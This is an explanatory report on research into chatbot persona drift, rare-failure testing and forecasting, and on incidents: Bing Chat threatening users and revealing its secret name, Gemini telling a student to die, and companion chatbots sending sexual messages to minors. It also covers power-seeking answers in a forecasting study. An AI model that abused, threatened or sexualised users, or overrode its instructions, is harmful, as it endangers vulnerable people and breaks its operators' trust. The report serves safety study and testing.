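However, attention may be the wrong thing to measure. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) instead measured the internal state of small open models, which is the set of numbers a model computes as it reads. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the two internal states were as the text went on. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. With α at 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to about a quarter.

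This experiment measured only the prompt's direct influence, because the text after the prompt was identical in both runs. In a real conversation, the prompt also shapes the first replies, which stay in the context window. After ten polite replies, a chatbot has those replies to continue from, even if the prompt itself now has little direct influence. By the same logic, a few hostile replies could come to influence the model more than the prompt does.

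Xiang also found that artificially boosting attention to the prompt stopped or reversed the fading, which is better evidence of a cause than Li and colleagues had. But the prompts were short passages, not the long lists of rules that companies write. Neither study measured hostility, and a lapse such as forgetting to answer in French is harmless.

### Characters other than the assistant

Language models first learn from text that includes novels and film scripts, so they can write as many characters besides the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research programmes, looked for traces of these characters inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

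The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity while it answered the same 240 questions in each role. They then took the average activity during ordinary assistant replies and subtracted the average across the roles. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space, which they call the assistant axis. A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model's state resembles its default character. When they pushed the models far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

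The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature and awareness. The models had no system prompt, so a fading system prompt cannot explain this difference.

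Drift makes harmful replies more likely but does not guarantee them. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had a model play one of the 275 roles in an opening exchange, then asked it a harmful question. The further the opening exchange was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers as a "demon" than as an "angel", though both were about equally far from the assistant.

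A method called activation capping provides evidence that drift is a cause of harmful replies and not just a symptom. Whenever the model's position falls below a set threshold, the program raises it to the threshold and leaves the rest of the model's activity unchanged. When users told Qwen and Llama to adopt a harmful character, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The researchers also used capping to replay conversations that had drifted badly. In one, Qwen had originally promised a lonely user "I will be with you forever", but with capping it suggested contact with other people.

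Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. This is hard to reconcile with the September study, in which Salmani and Lewis saw replies get worse while the user's messages became milder, which suggests that the earlier conversation matters a lot.

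The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. A user's latest message reflects some of the earlier conversation. In the experiment with roles, Lu and colleagues asked identical questions after different openings and got different rates of harmful replies. But the instruction to play a role was still in the context window, so this does not isolate the effect of the model's own earlier replies.

### The risk over 5, 50 and 200 turns

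Even without drift, a longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to produce a hostile reply. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one hostile reply in n turns is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is 0.5% for 5 turns, 4.9% for 50 and 18.1% for 200.

If turns were independent, limiting conversation length would not reduce the risk for a user who started a new conversation each time the limit was reached. Forty conversations of 5 turns contain the same 200 replies as one long conversation, so they would have the same 18.1% risk.

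Now suppose that a hostile reply stays in the context window and raises the chance that the next one is hostile to 90%, while the chance after an acceptable reply is still 0.1%. The expected number of hostile replies rises a great deal, but the chance of at least one stays the same, because every reply before the first hostile one is acceptable.

| Turns per conversation | Hostile replies per 1,000 conversations, independent turns | Hostile replies per 1,000 conversations, 90% carry-over |
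|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 50 | 50 | 407 |
| 200 | 200 | 1,892 |

If earlier turns can make later replies more hostile, short sessions help because each new one clears the context window. In that case, 1,000 users who each split their 200 turns into forty conversations would receive about 525 hostile replies in total instead of 1,892. Microsoft's cap of 5 turns on Bing Chat made sense only if turns influenced one another in some way like this.

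The 90% is illustrative, and real runs of bad replies can end. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen had taken on the character of an insider trader, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards its usual assistant character. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. But the user's reaction can make matters worse. In 20 of the 23 models Zeng and colleagues compared, users were more likely to be hostile right after the chatbot had apologised. If the apologies mostly followed mistakes, a poor reply may provoke a rude message, which then affects the tone of the next reply.

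The assumption that replies are independent also fails because some conversations are riskier than others from the start. Suppose one conversation in ten has a 1% risk of a hostile reply per turn, perhaps because of its subject, and the others have none. The average is still 0.1% per reply, but only 8.7% of 200-turn conversations would contain a hostile reply, instead of the 18.1% expected if every turn had the same independent risk. A developer who knows only the average rate therefore cannot tell how many users will receive a hostile reply, or how long the hostility will last.

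### How far the experiments explain Bing Chat

Microsoft has not published Bing Chat's model or its training data, so every account of the chatbot's hostility is partly guesswork. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI outside Microsoft, gave the best-known explanation in a comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Willison, who shared some of the same suspicions, described it as speculation.

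Branwen argued that Microsoft had an early GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fine-tuning that rewards a model for replies people rate highly. On this account, Microsoft hurriedly trained the model to imitate sample dialogues instead. Such a model has seen few examples of how to recover from a bad reply, so a conversation that goes wrong tends to get worse.

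Part of the evidence that Microsoft's chatbot was released without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a public talk by Sarah Bird, who led the company's engineering work on responsible AI. Bird described fine-tuning and thousands of simulated hostile conversations but never mentioned reinforcement learning. Another commenter objected that practitioners often use "fine-tuning" to include reinforcement learning, in which case Bird's wording proves little. Branwen was right that the chatbot used an early GPT-4, but he also regards the lack of RLHF as confirmed, although OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft mentioned only that the model needed more training.

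Other outsiders guessed differently. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, was surprised at how poor the fine-tuning seemed, but also suggested that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models. Gary Marcus suggested in *Communications of the ACM* that Microsoft had applied existing RLHF to a newer model and that it had not worked. The chatbot would behave erratically if any of these guesses were right, so researchers cannot tell from records of its conversations which one is.

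Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote on Twitter that some users had sent very rude or strange messages for several turns, until the model stopped distinguishing their messages from its own and began to predict the user's next message instead of answering. This supports the tone-matching explanation, at least for long arguments. Parakhin added that most conversations lasted one to three turns and that Microsoft had only recently discovered the drift in longer ones. The company had apparently paid little attention to long conversations before the launch.

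The experiments best explain Kevin Roose's long conversation with Bing. It was largely about the chatbot's identity and feelings, a subject on which Lu and colleagues' models drifted most. Bing's declarations of love also resemble Qwen's promise to the lonely user. Bing revealed the name Sydney to Roose even though its system prompt included an instruction to keep it secret, which is consistent with the prompt having lost influence.

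These explanations fit the threats to Marvin von Hagen much less well. Bing called him a potential threat in answer to his opening question, before tone, length or an earlier bad reply could have had an effect. It then put its rules above his safety, so the system prompt seems to have had too much influence rather than too little. Weak fine-tuning and hostile-seeming search results fit this case better. So does the idea that Bing was imitating a fictional character, since stories about computers that guard their secrets are common.

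The models in the 2026 experiments mostly went wrong by agreeing too much, whereas Bing argued with its users. One commenter on Branwen's theory thought an "utter lack of sycophancy" was among Bing's most striking traits. The experiments also used newer models without web search. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test chatbots through the interfaces that the public uses. If Microsoft still has the original model, it could ask the model von Hagen's first question again, with and without the search results.

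## Gemini's message telling a student to die, and how tests miss rare outputs

In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, to die. Reddy had been using it for homework about older people. Unlike some of the people Bing Chat threatened, he had not argued with the chatbot or asked about its nature. Nobody outside Google knows why it replied that way. If such replies are as rare as Google suggested, ordinary release testing had little chance of finding one.

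### The homework conversation

The shared transcript, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), contains 20 messages from Reddy. He began with a question about money problems in retirement, then asked Gemini to rewrite its answers as paragraphs, in simpler words or at greater length. Later he pasted in quiz questions, including their numbers and answer options. Several were about the abuse of older people. Gemini's answers were bland and sometimes wrong. When a question asked for a type of psychological abuse, it chose financial blackmail over harassment and threats.

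Reddy's last message contained two true-or-false questions, one about children in households headed by a grandparent and the other about whether people's social networks grow as they age. The word "Listen" and some blank lines separated them. Gemini answered neither question. It addressed its reply to "you, human" and continued, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." It called Reddy a burden on society and a stain on the universe, then asked him to die.

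Reddy's sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, told CBS News that they were both "thoroughly freaked out" and that she had wanted to throw all her devices out of the window (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). Reddy said the message had scared him for more than a day. He later told CBS News Detroit that he had used Gemini several times before without trouble, and that he slept badly for days after the message (*Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*). Both siblings were glad he had not been alone, and they worried about what the same message might do to someone already considering self-harm.

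### Google's explanation

Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was one of them. It said the reply violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. But the message was grammatical and its meaning was clear, and the siblings thought that calling it "non-sensical" played down the danger.

Google told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the incident appeared to be isolated. The company was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation while it investigated. According to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'*, the investigation found no sign of a systemic problem, but Google could not rule out that someone had maliciously tried to elicit the reply.

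Google did not say in these statements what had caused the reply, what it had changed, or why Gemini's safety filters, which it said prevent violent and dangerous discussions, had let the message through. The word "isolated" is hard to assess without knowing how Google looked for other cases. If it counted complaints, it would have missed every case that users did not report.

### Did hidden input provoke the reply?

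Many people who read the transcript suspected a trick, because the last reply had so little to do with the question. Al-Sibai, in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*, described theories that Reddy had either set up a "Gem", a custom persona for Gemini, to misbehave or inserted a message and then hidden it. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* suggested that the instruction might have been in a Google Docs file that the shared page did not show. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter thought the stray "Listen" marked a spoken instruction missing from the transcript.

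The "Listen" may be a button label copied from an online quiz. Brightspace, a website that many universities use for coursework, can place a "Listen" button on every quiz question, as the University of South Dakota's *ReadSpeaker for D2L* explains. Anyone who copied two neighbouring questions together could easily have copied the label too. Nobody has confirmed that Reddy's course used Brightspace, but his other messages clearly came from an online quiz.

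Reddy denied doing anything to provoke the reply. Google could presumably check its records for a custom persona or an attached file, and it had a strong motive to report one. It never did, though it also declined to tell CBS News whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply. A doctored screenshot is unlikely, since the conversation was on Google's site and the company accepted that Gemini had written the message. Hidden input remains possible, but nobody has produced direct evidence of it.

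Other users continued the shared conversation before Google closed it. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* relays posts from X in which one user replied "But I don't want to" and received further drafts urging death. Another user reported getting bad replies "pretty often" after adding a space at the end of a message. These second-hand reports suggest that something about this conversation made hostile replies much more likely than usual. They don't settle whether hidden input was involved, because a continued conversation might have included any hidden instruction too. The first hostile message could also have prompted more once it was in the context window.

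Some possible explanations don't require hidden input. Commenters under *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a LessWrong post, suggested that Gemini was giving an example of the verbal abuse in the quiz, or that the exchange resembled a story in which a machine loses its temper after too many dull questions. The second idea has some support in the transcript, because a chatbot had evidently written part of the text Reddy pasted in, which includes a remark that its author "cannot personally feel emotions". That text may have made the model slightly more likely to write as a fictional machine. Gradual drift in a long conversation fits less well, because the 19 earlier replies were all ordinary.

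### How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

One Hacker News commenter found the message unsurprising because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will often give one-in-a-million replies. The arithmetic is sound, but Gemini's actual failure rate is unknown.

The calculation for the turns of a conversation also applies to tests. If each reply has a probability p of being a failure, n independent tests will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, while a chatbot that writes 100 million replies a day would produce about 100 failures daily. Even a million tests, which would contain one failure on average, would have a 37% chance of finding none.

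When n tests find no failures, the developer can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and that of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests | Chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure | Upper bound if the tests find none | Failures a day at that bound, with 100 million replies |
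|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower than this bound. The bound also assumes that the grader recognises every failure, and if the grader misses half of them, it doubles to 6/n. The test prompts must also be a random sample of what users will send, which is one argument for building tests from real conversations. For example, ten thousand safe replies to requests for weapons instructions put no useful limit on how often a chatbot will abuse a student who asks for help with a gerontology quiz.

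Prompts, like conversations, can differ in risk, so a low average may hide a few prompts that fail far more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for rare failures by repeatedly sending five small open models the same 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to get past the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied replies to each, 74% drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

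Another language model graded these replies, so some of the increase could be grading error. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 acceptable replies, then with 10,000 replies per request, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the chatbot never failed. The experiment still makes it hard to treat one good reply as proof that a prompt is safe.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

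Developers want to estimate the risk from billions of prompts without running billions of tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this. The method measures the probability that each test prompt will produce a bad reply, called its elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it did. This distinguishes a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if neither produces a bad reply during the test.

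The method works as follows.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. The score at that point, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the riskiest of those prompts.

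Suppose, as a made-up example with only two points, that the riskiest prompt in every 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing the bad reply, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

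The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on such a plot. They give some reasons for this assumption, but the main support is that the distribution often fits the data.

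### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts for several Claude models, then compared the forecasts with results from far more prompts. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a program can compute from the model's probabilities for each token without generating replies. They made the forecasts by fitting a line to the ten highest scores and, for comparison, also fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

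The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts from the line were too low in 34% of cases, and those from the bell curve in 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because a developer may rely on them when deciding to release a product.

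A second experiment was closer to the Gemini case because nobody was trying to cause harm. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and tested whether any would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-protective answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A model's choice between two listed answers may not reflect what it would write freely.

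The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, which is doubtful when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. Ten prompts are also few, so a different test set can give quite a different line. The experiments covered increases of up to 1,000-fold, but going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million real ones is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at larger scales but could not check this.

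A forecast, like a benchmark, covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Google's testers could have estimated the risk of Gemini telling a user to die only if they had thought to measure it.

### Tests and improvements since 2025

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) soon found a problem with the assumption about the source of the prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they tried the forecast on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and that the dataset marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the riskiest of another 2,050.

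Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high. The difference probably comes from the prompts. For each substance, Jones and colleagues used one model with one instruction to generate all the prompts, so the riskiest prompts in a small sample resembled those in a large one. Real users' prompts are more varied. If one prompt in a hundred million is especially dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for that.

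Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its failures are easier to forecast. During training they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for public use, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk, since a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a chatbot had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible typically improved the forecast for one small model by a factor of 3.3.

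The probability that a prompt will produce an abusive message is also hard to measure. A developer can quickly compute the probability of one exact sentence, but an abusive message could take countless forms, and estimating their total probability by generating many responses and counting the abusive ones is slow. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for a sufficiently rare output, this kind of estimate will almost certainly be zero.

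Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful replies. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces such replies more often, collect replies from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version writes a certain reply once in 100 attempts and the original would write it once in a million, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

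They also used these estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on untested prompts, so forecasters need not rely on the probability of one exact sentence. But harmless rewording of a prompt sometimes changed its risk by several powers of ten. A developer who had tested Reddy's last message without the stray "Listen", or with a different question before it, might have measured a very different risk.

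The unsafe version also has to produce the same kinds of bad replies as the original. If it seldom produces one of them, the estimate becomes unstable or collapses, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). Angell and colleagues made their models less likely to refuse harmful requests. That change might do little to bring out unprovoked abuse like the message Reddy received, since he had asked for nothing that Gemini should have refused.

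*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples from the original model and doesn't use the unsafe version. While the replies are still being generated, the method shifts computing effort towards those that seem to be leading to the rare output.

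## Sexual messages from companion chatbots, including to minors

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or character, have sent sexual messages to children and to adults who did not want them. Testers posing as teenagers have received such messages within a single conversation. In the best-documented cases, involving Replika, Snapchat's My AI, Meta's chatbots and Character.AI, the main cause was a decision the company made about its product.

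### Replika's unwanted advances

The American company Luka has offered the chatbot Replika since 2017 and marketed it as "a companion who cares". Users can choose whether it acts as a friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner, and some of these settings cost money. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied 154,315 English reviews of Replika posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023.

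The researchers first dropped very short reviews, and long ones that would have been expensive to process. A program that detects sentiment then picked out 35,105 negative reviews, and GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of those as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Two people read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800. They sorted these by what had happened, and could put a review in more than one category.

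| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Chatbot sent or asked for unwanted photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Flirtation led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or "stop" commands failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances came very early | 79 | 9.9% |
| Role-play became uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

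One reviewer chose the chatbot's "brother" setting to avoid sexual advances but received them anyway. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors, including one in elementary school.

The 800 reviews are probably an undercount, because people checked only the reviews GPT-3.5 had flagged, and the sentiment program had already removed every positive one. But nobody can verify an app review, and annoyed users may be more likely to write one. The figures are therefore a much better guide to the kinds of complaint than to how many users received advances.

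Luka's commercial choices probably explain much of the behaviour. In September 2022 the company let Replika's avatars send selfies. At first only female avatars could send erotic ones, but in December Luka added them for male avatars. Complaints of harassment peaked that month at 2.97% of all reviews. (The study gives the date as December 2023, but its data end before then.) Many users received a blurred sexual picture and then an offer to subscribe, so at least some of the advances served as advertising. Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in February 2023. Press coverage may have affected the number of reviews, but the peak came before most of it.

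Training on user feedback may have made the problem worse. Luka told the Italian data protection authority that it refined its model using snippets of conversation and users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", according to the authority's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025). If users who enjoyed flirting reacted more often than users who disliked it, this training would have taught one shared model to flirt with everyone. That could also explain why some reviewers saw no change after repeatedly downvoting the advances.

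Testing for this fault before release would have taken little effort. A tester could have chosen the friend or sibling setting, talked about ordinary things and counted the chatbot's sexual advances.

### Italy's order and the removal of erotic role-play

Italy acted first, after journalists had tested Replika. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) is an urgent order to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The authority had found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block users who said outright that they were children, and it kept sending them unsuitable replies. The age limits were also inconsistent. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while the terms set by its developer, Luka, banned only children under 13 and required parental permission up to 18.

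Luka blocked access from Italy. In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend its order if the company added an age check at registration, a waiting period to stop rejected children from retrying with a different birth date, and a way to report inappropriate replies. Luka set the waiting period at 24 hours. The check still relied on the date of birth the user typed in.

In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika (Garante privacy, *AI: The Italian Data Protection Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, 2025). It found that in February 2023 Luka had no age verification and no proper legal basis for using people's data, and that the newer age check was still deficient in several respects. Luka appealed against these formal findings. The findings concern data protection, so they do not settle whether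 sending the sexual messages was itself unlawful.

Many adult users had wanted the sexual messages. When Luka removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some described the change as the loss of a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School later studied the episode and found that users felt their companion's identity had changed, and that this feeling was associated with mourning. By the end of March, Luka had restored sexual conversations for people who had been active on 1 February, but not for new users.

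The distress shows that an abrupt restriction can also do harm, though not that Luka was wrong to restrict the feature. Luka already had settings meant to separate users who wanted a romantic partner from those who didn't. If the settings had worked, the company could have protected users who didn't want one, except children who lied about their age, without taking anything away from those who did.

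### My AI in an app for teenagers

Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, accepts users from the age of 13. In February 2023 its owner, Snap, gave paying subscribers a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, and in April it offered My AI to all users. The chatbot appeared in the app as another contact.

In March Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, published a test conversation with My AI from an account registered to a 13-year-old girl. When the tester, writing as the girl, described plans for a trip with a 31-year-old man she had just met, My AI responded cheerfully. It later gave advice on making her first sexual experience with him special. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* told My AI he was 15, and it gave him tips on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party.

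My AI made no advances of its own in these tests. It sounded like a helpful assistant, and some of its advice might have been unremarkable for an adult. Snap had put a general-purpose model into an app used by many children, and the model did not take the user's registered age into account. After the tests, Snap announced that My AI would use the birth date on the account, even when the user didn't mention their age. This could help only with children who had registered their real birth date. Ignoring the registered age also doesn't fully explain the failures, since both testers had given the chatbot strong clues about the user's age in the conversation.

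Snap also reported that only 0.01% of My AI's replies broke its rules on language. Snap counted replies that contained things such as sexually explicit terms or references to violence. That count could easily miss a friendly, mildly worded answer to a 13-year-old, so it was poorly suited to the problem Raskin had found.

No regulator found that My AI had harmed children. The UK's Information Commissioner provisionally found in October 2023 that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to children, but closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a fuller assessment. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission said it had referred to the Department of Justice a complaint about My AI's risks to young users. A referral means the agency suspects a breach of the law, which a court would still have to establish.

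### Meta's written standards

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

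Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said the examples in question were mistakes and conflicted with the company's policies, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

Release testing against Meta's standards would not have exposed the problem. If a tester had posed as a 14-year-old and the chatbot had replied with a declaration of love, a grader following the standards would have marked the reply as acceptable, and more such tests would have raised the company's confidence in the product. Fine-tuning to the same standards would not have trained the model to avoid such replies. Reuters did not publish any of Meta's test results, so it is unknown how many romantic replies Meta's graders passed.

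The same problem affects statistics from live use. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests contrived and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to under-18s over 30 days. If Meta's classification followed the standards, that figure would leave out romantic conversations that most parents would want counted.

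In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls. This went much further than correcting the written rules used to train the model, perhaps because editing those rules doesn't change how a trained model behaves.

### Character.AI: allegations and settlements

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google researchers, lets users create characters and talk to those made by others. Many of its users were teenagers. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites an incident record describing its chatbots' "grooming, sexualized roleplay, and predatory behavior toward users posing as minors". Because users write the characters, a company that tests only its own model cannot know in advance what personalities they will give it.

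Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. She alleged that the chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused her son and that this led to his death. Other families later sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had died in November 2023.

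In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would offer a remedy, so the judge made no finding about the chatbot. In January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas for undisclosed amounts. A company may settle because it expects to lose, but also to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial.

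One claim in the lawsuits is that chatbots sent sexual messages to a child. Chat logs can largely settle this, and there is little doubt that Setzer's conversations were romantic and at times sexual. But a transcript alone may not show who wrote what, because Character.AI let users edit a character's replies. The company told CBS News that Setzer had written the most explicit passages this way.

The other claim, that the conversations caused a death, is much harder to establish. Garcia's case rested on her son's attachment to the character, his withdrawal from other activities, and the affectionate messages the character sent him shortly before he died. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that Setzer had told the character about suicidal thoughts, that it had discouraged him in one of those exchanges, and that a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. Heavy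 use before a death may mean that a teenager who was already unwell turned to the chatbot for comfort, that the chatbot made the illness worse, or both.

*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes Setzer's breakdown as "closely tied" to the relationship, which is a fair summary of the public evidence. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes his death among 1,331 child-related incidents but reports associations, not causes. No court has found that Character.AI caused a death, though the chatbot may still have played a part. A company doesn't need proof of causation to stop its characters from having romantic conversations with 14-year-olds.

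### Limits on minors and the sale of Character.AI

In October 2025, more than a year after Setzer's death, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18, and it did so in November. The company called these steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its competitors (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The change addressed the cause more directly than a better filter would have, provided the company could tell who was under 18.

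Legal claims continued after the settlements with the families. Phillips recounts in *The Ticker Tape* that Kentucky's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that the company had subjected the state's children to an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment". The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Dupré reports that it had large legal fees but also spent far more running the platform than it earned, so the lawsuits alone probably did not bankrupt it.

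The sale raised a new problem because the assets included children's intimate conversations. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million for the app and its user data. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the proposed deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, saying the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The judge approved the opening bid only on the condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors.

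Smirks and Pangs won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, while The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports a cash amount of $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Character.AI said under-18s' accounts and data would not go to Smirks and Pangs, and that the new owner was committed to its safety standards. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of that month.

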